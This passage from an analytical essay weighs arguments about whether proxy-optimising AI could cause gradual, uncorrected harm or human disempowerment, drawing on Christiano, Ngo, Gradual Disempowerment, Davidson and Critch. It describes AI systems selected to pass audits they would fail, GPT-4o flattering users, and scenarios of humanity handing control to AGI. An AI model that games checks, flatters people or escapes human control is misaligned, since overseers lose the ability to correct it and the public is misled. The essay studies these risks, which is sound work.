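Clarke thought Christiano had the third in mind but did not see why it was the most likely. One person in a related discussion pictured something similar, in which everyone alive has a great life but humanity loses more than 99 percent of the future's potential value. That person had described this to about six people interested in AI safety, all of whom instead imagined a world that was worse to live in from day to day.

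The disagreement affects how likely society is to correct course. In the third and fourth outcomes, people would be better off than their parents and have little reason to revolt. In the second, they would have more reason, unless the virtual realities were pleasant enough to distract them. Systems that only rank posts and set prices seem unable to produce the first outcome, and the other outcomes also assume technology far beyond such systems.

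Clarke compared two existing proxies to gauge the scale of the harm. CompStat might have done more harm than good, although the studies of American cities do not show that it increased serious crime. Pressure on academics to publish has damaged research, but much important work continues, and no clearly better system has appeared. A world full of failures like the one in academia would be disappointing, but few people would call it a catastrophe.

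Reversible failures might still matter if they left society less able to handle something worse. Clarke gave the example of an algorithm that recommends a complete lockdown in a pandemic because this would minimise deaths in the short term, but the lockdown's effects on mental health and prosperity cause more deaths later.

### The case for correction

Ngo started from the expectations that new technologies usually do more good than harm and that people tend to stop particular uses that are bad for humanity. He considered the second less reliable, since many harmful uses continue. But he expected unprecedented support for preventing a slow catastrophe, because the harm would also be unprecedented.

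He also doubted that competition would leave institutions with no choice. The largest technology companies held cash reserves of up to hundreds of billions of dollars and could afford to give up some profit. Governments could easily punish companies that caused serious harm, especially as many voters already distrusted big business. Governments already regulated finance, health care and education heavily to prevent much smaller risks. He thought public institutions were nearly immune to over-optimisation, since voters did not scrutinise laws closely enough to put politicians under that kind of pressure, and he would have welcomed more scrutiny.

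Ngo allowed for some races to the bottom, such as a competition to build the most addictive feed. But he thought most companies succeed through innovation, which is hard to measure. In his view, they would need to maximize efficiency only if technology stagnated, which is an odd prediction for an argument about rapid progress in AI.

The point about slack is weaker than it looks, because a company that can afford to correct a proxy may still choose not to. Facebook was very profitable when, to protect engagement, it chose a weaker version of its program for demoting harmful posts.

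Competition between countries might be harder to resist. Christiano had predicted that a state that slowed down would fall behind, but Ngo thought the United States did not seem very worried about falling behind China. Christiano replied that this was a major concern for American policymakers, particularly in defence. Ngo also argued that military advantage would probably depend on a few crucial technologies, and that a cold war would lead governments to supervise their economies more closely. Military competition also gives countries no reason to make news feeds more addictive.

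Another critic of Christiano's essay, writing at the end of the 2010s, told a story about the mathematician George Dantzig, who invented the simplex algorithm in the late 1940s. The algorithm efficiently finds the best solution to a large class of problems with many constraints. Dantzig later used it to plan his own diet and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer recommended. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he settled on a common-sense diet.

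The critic thought people usually try a new method everywhere, notice where it fails and stop using it there, rarely doing much harm along the way. The critic also saw no sign yet of the decline that Christiano predicted, although companies were already using a lot of machine learning.

One reply was that Dantzig could read the plan before he ate anything, whereas modern systems often act before anybody has checked their output. Another was that the scenario applies only once AI is responsible for most of the economy, perhaps more than 90 percent, so there is no precedent for it. If the second reply is right, the evidence doesn't count against Christiano's scenario, but the same reply can't defend the narrow version, which is supposed to be possible with systems already in use.

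Correcting course also depends on how easily people can find out what a system is doing. Clarke worried that machine-learning systems are harder to inspect than institutions, where people who tamper with the figures tend to get caught eventually. Shah replied that such systems are much easier to inspect than human brains, so replacing individual people with them would change little. One commenter objected that it is easier to learn why a newspaper editor put a story on the front page, because people can ask the editor. Shah seems to be right about pricing programs, since regulators can test them in a simulated market.

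### Whether checks become targets

Ngo expected deployment feedback, the slower and more expensive checks on systems already in use, to catch most gaming. He pointed out that whole academic disciplines might study the effects of the most powerful systems, with thousands of people working for many years. Because developers would learn slowly from these studies, trial and error could do little to produce systems that fool the researchers.

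Christiano expected developers to optimize AI systems to do well on these checks. Deployment feedback is by definition people's best estimate of whether a system is doing what they want, so developers will try several approaches and keep those that score well on it. They will also have records of many past failures, which they can use to train a program to predict what a thorough check would find. These predictions take little enough effort to produce that developers can train other systems on them.

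Much depends on this last step. Suppose grocers use 100 pricing programs, 20 of which overcharge, and a yearly audit catches nine out of ten that do. If grocers drop every program that fails, 82 remain, and only 2 of them overcharge. Now suppose a supplier can predict the audit's results perfectly. It generates 10,000 candidate programs, of which 2,000 overcharge and 200 of those would pass, and it sells the most profitable candidate that would pass. If overcharging is more profitable than anything the honest programs do, that candidate will be one of the 200. The audit would still catch nine out of ten overcharging candidates, but the supplier has selected one that it misses.

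Christiano thought the two kinds of feedback differed only in degree, while what people want is different from both. In his example, developers train a system on people's judgements after one week and check it against their judgements after one year, but care about how people would judge it after 100 years. A system that did well for a year might still fail over the century. Ngo thought a system that stayed reliable from a week to a year was unlikely to become misaligned enough to cause a disaster, because developers would have had to design it well for it to stay reliable that long.

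Companies have behaved largely as Christiano predicted. YouTube ranked videos by predicted survey answers, and OpenAI tested GPT-4o, which flattered users, on the same kind of approval it had partly trained the model on. But Ngo's hope could still be met even if some checks lose their independence. A regulator can vary its audits or keep the audit data from suppliers. Nobody had trained the software at German petrol stations to avoid detection by the economists who eventually studied it.

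### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* gives a different reason why correction might fail. People influence institutions deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions also serve people because they depend on them, and that this dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60 percent of GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent. Companies need workers, who spend their wages on what they want. States need people to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff the bureaucracy, and soldiers and officials can refuse orders. Governments funded mainly by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to involve them less in politics. Even harmful ideologies need living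 followers, so those that badly damaged their own communities tended to disappear.

If AI could do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, these protections would weaken together. People would lose their wages, governments would tax AI profits instead of citizens, and automated security forces would not refuse orders. Repairing one institution could weaken another. For example, if the state supported everyone who had lost their wages, they would depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes or labor.

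Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people remain comfortable but lose their share of influence, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. They propose remedies such as taxes on AI revenue, mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and faster democratic processes. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more profit people must give up to follow a rule, the stronger their incentive to evade it. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

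They also want to measure it, for instance by tracking AI's share of GDP or how many major corporate decisions AI makes. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that most such measures don't separate uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. For example, someone who has AI write all their code may have lost influence or may simply be getting more done.

This argument doesn't require agentic AI, since Kulveit and colleagues think people and institutions could bring about the loss by following their local incentives. But it depends heavily on general AI. They note that earlier technologies automated narrow tasks and left people free to move to other work, while AI may compete with people across nearly all mental work. In a society that used only narrow systems, companies would still need workers and governments would still need taxpayers, so by the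 paper's own reasoning, people would keep most of the protection that Kulveit and colleagues fear losing. One part of the argument does apply to narrow systems. Where a market already rewards harm, better software will help companies profit from it more efficiently.

### Davidson's objections

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson (2025) found it hard to see how everyone could lose influence if AI was well aligned, meaning that it did what people wanted. He thought the most convincing accounts of gradual disempowerment either involved misaligned AI or ended with a few people holding nearly all the power.

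He objects on economic grounds that people would still own capital after they stopped earning wages. If AI systems earned nothing, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. If the systems did earn wages, competition might push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. He also argues that the heads of the leading states and companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them of a coming disaster, and would be few enough to reach an agreement.

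One of the paper's authors replied that property and taxation both need a state to enforce them, so more depends on the state. Another participant added that a worker who loses their savings can keep earning, while a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. Formal power can also lose its practical effect. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has little say in how the government spends them. In an interview with Wiblin, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, gave the similar example of English aristocrats, who owned the land and had the political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution.

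A commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power gradually and peacefully. Parliament's side executed Charles I, and James II lost his throne when he defied Parliament. Later kings gave up power knowing what had happened to those who resisted. That history looks more like a violent takeover than a slow drift, and pricing software has no comparable way to force people to give up power.

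Davidson also argued that people could respond to gradual disempowerment as it emerged, because they would understand it better by then and could use powerful AI to help. This is a good reason not to settle every detail now, but it is less reassuring about harms that are hard to see, such as the narrowing of research topics.

Davidson found the argument more convincing than he had expected when he tried to construct its strongest version. In that version, companies might be able to build truthful AI but sell flattering AI, because the market responds to what customers like in the short term. Customers and politicians would prefer systems that justified what they were already doing, so few people would hear a warning, and those who did might treat it as an attack. This comes close to Christiano's original worry about measurable goals. Davidson still did not think the threat was large, because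 AI has to be truthful where people can check it, which might make it truthful elsewhere, and because companies' own employees would want honest advice.

The exchange about wages and pensions resembles a concern about autonomy that Ngo raised in March 2026. He defines autonomy roughly as the ability to survive and pursue one's plans even when others are hostile. In one of his examples, moving American manufacturing abroad was efficient but left even military supply chains dependent on China. He argued that economists tend to consider small changes under normal conditions, while political power depends on what would happen in the worst case.

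This strengthens the case for the dependency route, because a society can give up its ability to change course through a series of profitable decisions. But Ngo did not say he had changed his mind about narrow AI, and the two positions are compatible. He doubted in 2021 that competition would force institutions to adopt harmful systems, and his 2026 description of what people lose when they choose efficiency applies whether or not anything forces them to choose it.

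### How fast failures and repairs arrive

A bad long-run outcome may not require lock-in if unrepaired harms leave society too weak to survive a shock. Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this the *accumulative* hypothesis. *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes a passage in which Kasirzadeh describes AI-related damage to economic and political structures building up until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

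Whether damage keeps building up depends on whether repairs increase as failures accumulate. Suppose 100 new proxy failures appear every year. If people repair a fifth of outstanding failures each year, the backlog stops growing at 500, when repairs reach 100 a year. If regulators and courts can handle only 60 a year, the backlog keeps growing by 40 a year. Christiano's prediction that repairs will become too complex for human reasoning resembles the second case. Ngo expected something closer to the first, because an automated economy would let people track many more variables than they can now and analyse them with better tools.

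Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They say people who expect superintelligence to transform everything often ignore these bottlenecks, while people who want to protect existing institutions treat them as a reason to stop thinking. If clinical trials limit how soon AI can produce new medicines, for example, they would ask how to make trials faster. They think institutions provide stability but also need serious reform, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They published these views to launch a research organisation devoted to them, so they have a stake in the approach.

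Slow institutions can delay both new failures and their repair, but for many narrow systems they delay only the repair. A company that already runs a feed can change its ranking for every user overnight, without waiting for any other organisation. It can reverse a change just as fast if it wants to, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. If it prefers to keep the change, correction has to come from courts and legislatures, which often take years.

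Dependence can also grow slowly enough to seem ordinary. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) counts electricity and the internet, like AI, as "normal" technologies. Electricity was Clarke's example of something people could no longer give up. A technology can therefore spread at a normal pace and still become very hard to give up, although hardly anyone wants to give up electricity.

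### Probability estimates

Published estimates of the danger mostly concern more capable systems. In 2024, Critch, who described the production web, gave a 50 percent chance that humanity would gradually hand control of the Earth to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and go extinct as a result. He put 40 of those 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040, and expected the last people to die between 2040 and 2050. He reasoned that automated industries could together sustain an economy without people.

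Davidson guessed that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI was a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He called his notes very rough and had spent only a couple of days on them.

The two estimates are not direct opposites, because Critch's also covers AI that isn't well aligned. Neither applies to the narrow version, since a price-setting system can't run a mine or replace a government's taxpayers. Estimating the narrow version's fifth premise would require judging how likely people are to notice and repair a harm in a given year, and whether that chance is falling.
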